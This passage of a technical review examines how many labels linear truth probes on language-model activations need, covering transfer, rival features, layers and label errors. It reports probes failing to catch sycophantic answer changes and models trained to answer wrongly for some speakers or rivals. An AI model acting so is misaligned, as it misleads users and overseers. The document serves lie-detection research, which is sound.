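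Thresholds also transfer poorly. With their default thresholds, the probes of Azizian and colleagues accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers on an unseen task, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. An adjustment designed for new tasks cut the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with better transfer. They wrote statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fictional story or as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 in AUROC on two kinds of lying:

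- In the sycophancy test, the model changed its answer to a science question to match that of a user who claimed to be an expert. The comparison cases had the same question and biography, but the model kept its original answer.
- In the other test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues then counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones.

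Because of what the labels mean in the second test, a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would score 0 on it, so a low score there is not necessarily a fault. The sycophancy result is more worrying for anyone who wants to detect false answers, because a probe trained on five varied types of truth didn't generalize to social pressure. Training on all the domains together gave high scores on every one, including both kinds of lying.

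Ying and colleagues also give a reason to discount the low cosine similarities between directions from different tasks, which Azizian and colleagues cite as part of their argument. Ordinary cosine similarity, which also counts directions in which activations barely vary, explained 56% of the differences in transfer between Ying and colleagues' probes, while a version weighted by the variance of the test data explained 98%. This does not cast doubt on the drops in performance that Azizian and colleagues measured.

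These studies suggest that labelling diverse statements helps most when they include the kind the probe will be used on. A few labelled examples of that kind will probably help more than another large dataset of a different kind.

### Planted features and what labels must rule out

Farquhar and colleagues planted rival features in text to see which ones probes would detect. In the simplest test, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla-70B, the accuracy of unsupervised methods at classifying whether a review was positive then fell to 50%. Many CCS runs instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels still worked well, as it did in all their experiments.

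A few labels are usually enough to rule out this kind of rival. Each random word matches the review's sentiment half the time, so the chance that the words fit n labels perfectly, in one orientation or the other, is 2^(1−n), or 3% for six labels. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B with other random words, and supervised logistic regression reached 94% accuracy while CCS reached 53%. They raised CCS to 77% without labels by grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately.

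In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random, and the unsupervised probes tracked Alice's opinion. Labels exposed the problem because Alice was wrong half the time. In real text, experts and other speakers are usually right. If Alice were right 90% of the time, it would take 29 randomly chosen labels for a 95% chance of including at least one of her mistakes. Even if a tenth of the labels contradicted her opinion, a plain mass-mean probe could still mostly track it, as it tracked association in the city example. It is much more efficient to look for statements that Alice gets wrong and label those.

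Farquhar and colleagues also note that their probe may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer, rather than tracking the opinion itself. Labelling examples where Alice expresses her view in other words would help distinguish these two possibilities.

In a third test, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly unless the text was about a company, in which case she deliberately answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues oriented the CCS probes using only texts on other topics. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they did well on everything else. Only labels on texts about companies could have revealed this, and a handful would have been enough.

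Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this third result on three other models, where CCS remained accurate, so whether a probe follows such a character depends on the model. You can't tell from a probe's accuracy on the other topics whether it follows the character.

### When truth and human belief coincide

Labelling statements on which truth and a correlated feature differ helps a probe learn truth instead of that feature. Labellers can't do this when the feature is their own belief, because they mark a statement true when they believe it. A probe that tracks the labeller's beliefs therefore fits every label, and adding topics or negations or balancing the set of statements doesn't change this.

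Labels can at least separate truth from some kinds of human belief. Marks and Tegmark list three properties that their simple statements can't distinguish from truth: being uncontroversial, being widely believed and being believed by educated people. Statements about common misconceptions separate truth from what is widely believed, since a labeller can look up the correct answer. Errors that specialists have corrected but educated people still believe can separate truth from what educated people believe. But labelling more statements from the same reference books can't separate truth from what the best-informed people believe.

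Calculators and later events slightly extend the range of statements that can be labelled, adding some that people would often misjudge at the time the model reads them. A calculator can check a multiplication that nobody could judge by eye, and a prediction about next month can be labelled reliably once the month is over. These methods don't help with questions that have no such check, and a model could still represent what a person with the right instruments would conclude rather than whether the statement is true.

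How serious this is depends on whether models have a separate feature for human belief, and whether a probe would learn that feature instead of the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think that models probably represent the beliefs of many groups, because predicting internet text requires modelling what different political groups, cultures and famous people would write. Laurito and colleagues give the same concern as a reason to avoid human labels. But unsupervised methods can't single out the model's own knowledge either, and Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unclear whether supervised or unsupervised methods face the harder task.

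### From easy statements to hard ones

When nobody can judge the answers to hard questions, a probe has to be trained on easy statements and generalise to the hard ones. Bao and colleagues see their results as reason to hope that it can. Their probes, trained on simple facts, both plain and negated, also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. If a model uses one representation of truth for everything it knows, easy statements could be enough to find that representation.

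Poulis and colleagues tested this hope by making statements harder without requiring new facts. Their simplest statements place one city in one country. Their hardest read "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece", followed by six cities, so the model has to count cities as well as recall where they are. They found that transfer became much worse after a few such steps, and that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts. They found a similar limit with arithmetic.

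A probe trained on simple statements can fail on harder ones for two reasons. The probe may have learned a feature that matches truth only in simple statements, in which case better-chosen labels could help. Or the model may not have computed the answer by the layer that the probe reads, in which case no labels would help at that layer. Training a second probe on the hard statements distinguishes the two. If it succeeds at the same layer, the information was present there and the first probe had not learned to use it.

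Such tests need hard statements with known answers, so they can't directly check the most important case, statements whose answers are unknown. They can still show when a probe fails to transfer. For instance, Canavan and colleagues' labelled number comparisons did not stop probes from following political leaning. For now, it is reasonable to expect transfer between factual statements of similar difficulty, especially in larger models, but not from recall to multi-step reasoning or from neutral statements to answers given under pressure.

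### A labelling procedure

The first step, before labelling anything, is to list the properties in the data that could be mistaken for truth. The table gives such properties from the experiments above, along with statements that separate them from truth.

| Rival property | Statements that set it against truth |
| --- | --- |
| City and country are closely associated | Negated statements, both true and false |
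| The first number is larger | "Smaller than" statements |
| The text is probable | Improbable true statements and probable false ones |
| The last part of the statement is true | "Both A and B", where A is false and B is true |
| A speaker in the prompt agrees | Cases where the speaker is wrong |
| People commonly believe it | Misconceptions and their corrections |
| A person rather than a model wrote it | True and false answers written by the same model |

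Even in careful datasets, some features other than truth still predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark chose the two halves of their "both A and B" statements independently, each with a 71% chance of being true, so that half of the combined statements were true. A probe that read only the second half would still be right 79% of the time. Only the 21% of statements with a false first half and a true second half can distinguish it from a probe that tracks the truth of the whole statement.

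The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose statements so that each rival is present in half of the true ones and absent from the other half, and do the same for the false ones. Random selection achieves this only roughly. With 16 labels, the chance correlation between truth and an unrelated rival is typically about 0.25.
2. Take a few statements from each of many topics and forms, rather than many from one. Include some of the kind on which the probe will be used, with the same prompt.
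3. Balance true and false statements within every topic and form. If someone writes "Paris is not in" and adds a random country, the result is nearly always true, and the probe can learn that "not" means true. Marks and Tegmark took similar care with their false city statements, drawing countries in proportion to how often they appeared in true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.
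4. Leave out one topic or form at a time, train on the rest and test on the part left out. Suppose there are 64 labels on four topics, each in plain and negated form, which gives eight groups of eight statements. Eight statements are too few to measure accuracy well, but they can reveal a reversal. A probe that is 80% accurate gets three or fewer right only about 1% of the time, while one that is 10% accurate does so more than 99% of the time.
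5. Spend any remaining labels on the groups where the probe failed, or on statements where candidate probes disagree. If one class is cheap to label, extra examples of it can help, but they should cover the same topics and forms as the scarce class. Otherwise the difference between the classes becomes partly a difference in subject, and the probe can learn that instead.

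## Why the number differs between models and datasets

Ten labels can be enough for one probe while several hundred are too few for another trained in the same way. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels gives a first indication of why. If accuracy levels off at a low value, more labels won't help, and the likely causes are facts the model lacks, a badly chosen layer or token, overlapping classes, or errors in the test labels. If accuracy is still rising slowly, the direction is hard to estimate, usually because activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. If accuracy is high on some kinds of statement and very low on others, the model probably represents truth differently across those kinds.

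### Separation, effective dimension and ceiling

In the Gaussian model of a mass-mean probe, the curve depends on the separation r (half the distance between the class centres, in standard deviations of the noise) and the effective dimension k. With n labels, half of them true,

accuracy ≈ Φ(r/√(1 + k/(nr²)))

With unlimited labels this becomes Φ(r), the ceiling.

| Separation r | Effective dimension k | Ceiling | Labels to come within 5 points of it |
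| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 36 | 99% | 4 |
| 2.5 | 360 | 99% | 39 |
| 1.25 | 36 | 89% | 44 |
| 0.65 | 127 | 74% | about 440 |

Changing k leaves the ceiling as it is, but halving r lowers it by ten points and multiplies the number of labels by eleven.

The first and last rows are rough estimates for real activations, based on measurements by Poulis and colleagues at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple city statements, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in activations, and probes were almost perfect. For statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, the truth direction accounted for 1.1% of the variance, and a probe trained on 1,400 of them reached an AUROC of 0.82. If the noise is equal in k directions, the truth direction's share of the variance is (r² + 1)/(r² + k) and the AUROC is Φ(√2·r). Taking r = 2.5 for the simple statements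 gives k = 36. For the counting statements, the AUROC gives r = 0.65, and the share of variance then gives k = 127.

The same model, at the same layer, may need about a hundred times as many labels to probe statements that count cities as statements that locate them. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the noise isn't equal in all directions. For the counting statements, a single direction unrelated to the probe accounted for 43% of the variance.

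### Measuring how hard the direction is to find

The ratio that Bao and colleagues used to choose a layer also predicts the number of labels. It divides the variance between the two class averages by the variance within the classes. In the Gaussian model this ratio, R, equals r²/k, and the angle between the estimated and true directions satisfies

cos² ≈ nR/(1 + nR)

With n = 1/R labels, the estimated direction is 45 degrees from the true one. That is about 6 labels for the simple city statements and 300 for the counting statements.

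You can check your own data by computing R from the labels you have and subtracting 1/n, because noise in the class averages adds about that much. With 20 labels, even activations that contain no information about truth would give a ratio of about 0.05. If the corrected ratio is small, training a probe on all the available labels can help explain why. A high AUROC means that true and false statements are well separated but the activations also vary in many other directions. A low AUROC suggests that the classes overlap, although it can also mean that there are still too few labels.

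Varied wording is one source of extra directions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this on models trained to make errors when the prompt mentions Bob but not when it mentions Alice. The score is 0 for a probe that follows Bob's errors and 1 for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. When the questions for Mistral-7B came in ten or more phrasings instead of one, the score for CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01. Ending every phrasing with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised it to 0.52.

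The mass-mean probe scored 0.74 both with one phrasing and with many. But it was trained on up to 4,000 labelled examples, enough to average out differences in wording, and ten would not be enough. A standard ending is a precaution that requires no labels.

### Facts the model doesn't know

If a model has never learned where a small town is, its activations for true and false statements about the town's location have no consistent difference for a probe to find. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out that a true/false probe will still classify such statements as true or false.

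When a model doesn't know some of the facts in a dataset, a probe's maximum accuracy is lower and it needs more labels. Suppose the model knows 60% of the facts, and the best possible direction classifies those with 99% accuracy. It classifies the rest correctly half the time, so the maximum accuracy is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 79%. The unknown facts also reduce the distance between the class averages to 60% of what it would be if the model knew every fact. Finding the direction equally well then takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels.

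Asking the model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, tests whether it can answer correctly without a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for spam by taking the model's highest score for any spelling of "Yes" and subtracting its highest score for any spelling of "No". They kept only test examples where the sign of the difference matched the label. The size of the difference can also help before labelling, since a value near zero suggests low confidence. Labelling only statements with a large difference avoids wasting labels on facts the model hasn't learned. However, the probe's accuracy then describes only statements of that kind, so accuracy on the unfiltered set is worth reporting too.

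A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the knowledge to answer it correctly. The quirky models had learned to answer Bob's prompts wrongly, but probes trained on correct labels could read the truth about hard questions almost as well from his prompts (AUROC 0.862) as from Alice's (0.867). Missing knowledge is the more likely explanation when prompting fails and probes trained with plenty of labels also fail at every layer.

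### The wrong layer or token

Layer 12, which Bao and colleagues chose for Llama-3.1-8B using factual statements, is too early for arithmetic. In the instruction-tuned version, the probes of Poulis and colleagues had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at that layer on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". Probes for counting cities also needed late layers as soon as the list grew from two cities to three. With two, the model can check each city separately without counting.

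The best layer to probe also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues found that it was layer 12 or 13 in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and layer 33 in those with 70 billion. In Llama-2-7B, Spanish translations were the only topic for which the variance ratio peaked clearly at one layer.

An earlier layer can be a safer choice than the latest layer with a high AUROC. In the quirky models, probes trained on Alice's prompts transferred well to Bob's in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's wrong answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* therefore proposes using the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin over 0.5. If the best layer reaches 0.90, this is the first layer at 0.88 or more.

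The study used this rule to compare probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. On the scale from 0 to 1, logistic regression on contrast pairs averaged 0.75, a mass-mean probe on the same pairs averaged 0.72, and CCS averaged 0.54. The dataset often mattered more than the choice between the two supervised probes. Logistic regression scored 0.92 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 0.40 on a set of science questions. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the study didn't vary the number of labels.

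The choice of token matters most when the prompt contains more than the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared a statement on its own with one preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions at the two prompts' final tokens were almost perpendicular in some layers. When they removed "Answer:", so that the prompt again ended with the statement, the direction was close to the one for the statement alone. A probe trained at a statement's full stop may therefore fail at the colon after "Answer".

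Researchers can check the layer and token by training probes at every layer, at both the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. This takes many labels, so statements that a computer can label, such as sums, are helpful if they resemble the target statements. If every linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests for this by training a small neural network with 128 hidden units at the same layer as the logistic probe. If the network does much better, more labels won't make a linear probe match it.

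### A more prominent feature

One strong feature unrelated to truth can raise the number of labels a probe needs as much as dozens of weak ones. For a plain mass-mean probe, an unrelated direction with t times the usual standard deviation has roughly the same effect as t⁴ ordinary directions, because its noise affects both the class averages and the score of each new statement.

Other features in a model can be much stronger than truth. For sums with one operation, the truth direction in Poulis and colleagues' work accounted for 1% of the variance at layer 25, while the largest direction perpendicular to it accounted for 33%. The true and false sums were still separable with 700 training labels. A probe can therefore reach high accuracy on a weak truth signal if it has enough labels, but with few labels it is likely to fit a stronger feature first.

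The leading principal components of unlabelled activations show which features are prominent. Researchers can read the statements that score highest and lowest on each component and, if these differ in length, topic or final word, balance that property between the true and false labelled statements. They can also remove the component, retrain the probe, and compare the new probe with the original by cross-validation. If accuracy rises, the feature was interfering with the probe, and if it falls sharply, the component contained information about truth.

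This check can't help if the feature matches truth in every labelled example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models whose answers match the truth for allies and reverse it for rivals. A probe trained only on prompts with allies can learn the model's answer instead of the truth. Because answers to rivals are reversed, a probe that predicts those answers with an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUROC of 0.05 for truth. Training on both kinds of prompt recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000. Two probes trained only on prompts with allies still tracked truth on rivals, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

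### Different directions for different kinds of input

Suppose plain statements and questions have perpendicular truth directions, each with r = 2.5. A mass-mean probe trained on equal numbers of both, with each kind centred separately, points halfway between the two directions. This lowers r to 2.5/√2 for each kind, so the accuracy ceiling falls from 99% to 96%. If the directions are opposite, as they are for plain and negated statements in some early layers, they cancel and the probe cannot separate true from false.

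One direction can still work for several kinds of input. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and found that they transferred to compound statements and questions, though on three topics the transfer was weaker when "or" rather than "and" joined the parts of a statement. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. This suggests that labelling simple facts can be more useful than labelling hard questions, even when the probe is for hard questions.

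Putting five worked examples in the MMLU prompt generally improved the probes. The benefit was almost the same when three of the five answers were wrong, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the format. Examples with unchecked answers might improve a probe without using any labels, at least on multiple-choice questions.

The threshold transferred less well than these results suggest. When Llama-3.1-8B generated answers to TriviaQA questions, 55% were correct. The maximum-margin probe accepted 80% of them, and 64% of the accepted answers were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. A few labelled answers from the new task would help set a stricter threshold.

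Instructions in the prompt can make probe directions more similar as well as less similar. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments at layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to city statements when the prompts had no instruction. When the prompts for both datasets asked about correctness, the probe's average AUROC on the city statements was 0.96. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. A meaningless prefix, "Green table running bright", also changed the directions, but less than the instructions did. Sums with three operations remained hard even with an instruction, and a probe trained and tested on them reached only 0.59 with "Is the following correct?".

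Text before a statement has similar effects. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared true-minus-false differences computed with and without a relevant passage. They were most alike near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and between layers 20 and 25 in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

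The passage also changed the distance between true and false activations. At the last layer, it multiplied the squared distance by between 0.85 and 1.34 across the four models and eight sets of statements. If the noise stayed the same, a mass-mean probe would need between 18% more and 25% fewer labels to find the direction equally well. This effect is modest compared with that of using a direction from the wrong kind of prompt.

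Irrelevant text can also affect a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed other sentences before answers to school science questions. On Llama-2-7B, an unrelated sentence changed the output of a logistic probe 0.85 times as much as a relevant one. Training the probe on answers preceded by relevant sentences reduced this ratio to 0.56.

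Training a probe on one kind of input and testing it on another at the same layer shows whether the two kinds share a truth direction. An AUROC near 1 means that they do, and one near 0 means that the direction is reversed. If the AUROC is near 0.5 although each kind has a good probe of its own, the kinds need separate labels or a prompt that brings their directions together. A second check, which needs no labels, is to add an unrelated sentence before some statements and count how many of the probe's verdicts change.

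### Wrong labels

If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong at random, the distance between the class averages shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. The errors average out with enough labels, but a mass-mean probe needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to find the direction equally well. This is 1.6 times as many with 10% wrong labels, 2.8 times with 20% and 25 times with 40%.

Systematic labelling errors don't average out, because they pull the probe's direction towards whatever feature causes them. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared random and systematic errors using a logistic classifier that sorted text into 12 topics from word frequencies. Random errors in 20% of 2,818 labels lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, while changing the same share of labels to an easily confused topic lowered it by 10.1 points. With 40% of labels wrong, the losses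 were 19.5 and 35.1 points respectively. The same mechanism applies to a truth probe, although this task wasn't about truth and the classifier didn't use activations.

Labels for question answering are prone to systematic errors, because software often assigns them by comparing each answer with a reference. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that its stored labels marked some correct answers as wrong because the answer was "true" and the reference was "yes". A probe trained on such labels may learn the format of an answer.

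Errors in the test labels also make a probe's maximum accuracy look lower. A probe that is right 95% of the time scores only 86% if a tenth of the test labels are wrong at random. Errors in the validation labels can lead researchers to choose the wrong settings. For this reason, Kantamneni and colleagues stopped using validation scores to choose between methods when they deliberately flipped up to half of the training labels.

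The simplest way to check for label errors is to relabel a random sample without looking at the first labels. If a sample of 59 statements contains no errors, the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. *Telling FIBS* used the language model Claude Fable 5 for a larger check of this kind and estimated that 0.74% of its labels were wrong. Checking the statements where a confident probe disagrees with the label finds errors faster, but it overestimates the error rate. It can also mislead the labeller if the model shares a common misconception, so each correction needs an independent source.

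### Whether larger models need fewer labels

A larger model may encode more facts and separate true statements from false ones more clearly, and either would reduce the number of labels a probe needs. Few studies have measured the effect of model size. The most direct evidence comes from Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes, which tended to need fewer positive examples on larger Qwen3 models, with exceptions.

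Larger models did not consistently need fewer labels in Sun and colleagues' work on predicting whether a model needs a tool. Qwen3-4B did as well with 90 labels as Qwen3-1.7B did with 900, but larger Qwen3 models did little better than Qwen3-4B with the same number of labels. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B were also almost equal with 90 labels. The comparison isn't exact, because each model's labels were based on its own failures.

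Three other studies found that probes transfer better in larger or more capable models, but none varied the number of labels, so they don't show that these models need fewer. Bao and colleagues trained on the same statements for all eight of their Llama models and found better transfer to negated statements in the more capable ones. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice of probe hardly mattered. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* and Marks and Tegmark also found better transfer in larger models. Size doesn't always improve consistency. Schouten and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B was not consistently better than the 7-billion-parameter version at ignoring irrelevant sentences.

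### Two cases

Suppose someone reads that ten labels are enough for a truth probe and tries this on two datasets. The measurements below are invented, but anyone could take real ones using the checks above.

The first dataset has plain and negated statements about cities, and the model has 70 billion parameters. The model answers 99% of the questions correctly, a second labeller finds no errors, and a probe trained on plain statements has an AUROC of 0.99 on negated ones. With all the labels, the variance ratio R is 0.17 and the ceiling is 99%, which gives r = 2.5 and k ≈ 36. The formula predicts 98% accuracy from ten labels, so the published claim should hold here.

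The second dataset mixes trivia with arithmetic, and the model has 3 billion parameters. With 20 labels, the probe is only slightly better than chance. The checks find three problems:

- A quarter of the questions are arithmetic, and probes for them work only in later layers than the one in use.
- The model doesn't know the answers to another 15%, so the layer contains the truth about only 60% of the questions.
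- The software that compared answers with references got a tenth of the labels wrong, in both the training and test sets. The errors look random.

For the remaining 60%, r is 1.5 and k is 100. The table shows how many labels it takes to find a direction that is 85% accurate on those questions, and that direction's accuracy on the whole test set.

| Questions and labels | Labels needed | Accuracy | Ceiling |
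| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 60%, correct labels | 41 | 85% | 93% |
| All questions, correct labels | 113 | 71% | 76% |
| All questions, a tenth of labels wrong | 176 | 67% | 71% |

Without the checks, the designer would see 67% accuracy after 176 labels and might conclude that the model has no usable truth direction. Labelling a thousand more questions could add at most 4 points. The designer would do better to correct the labels, train a separate probe for arithmetic at a later layer, and leave out trivia questions on which the model is unsure. The trivia probe would then need about 41 labels to reach 85%, which is still four times the published number because the classes are closer together and the activations vary in more directions.
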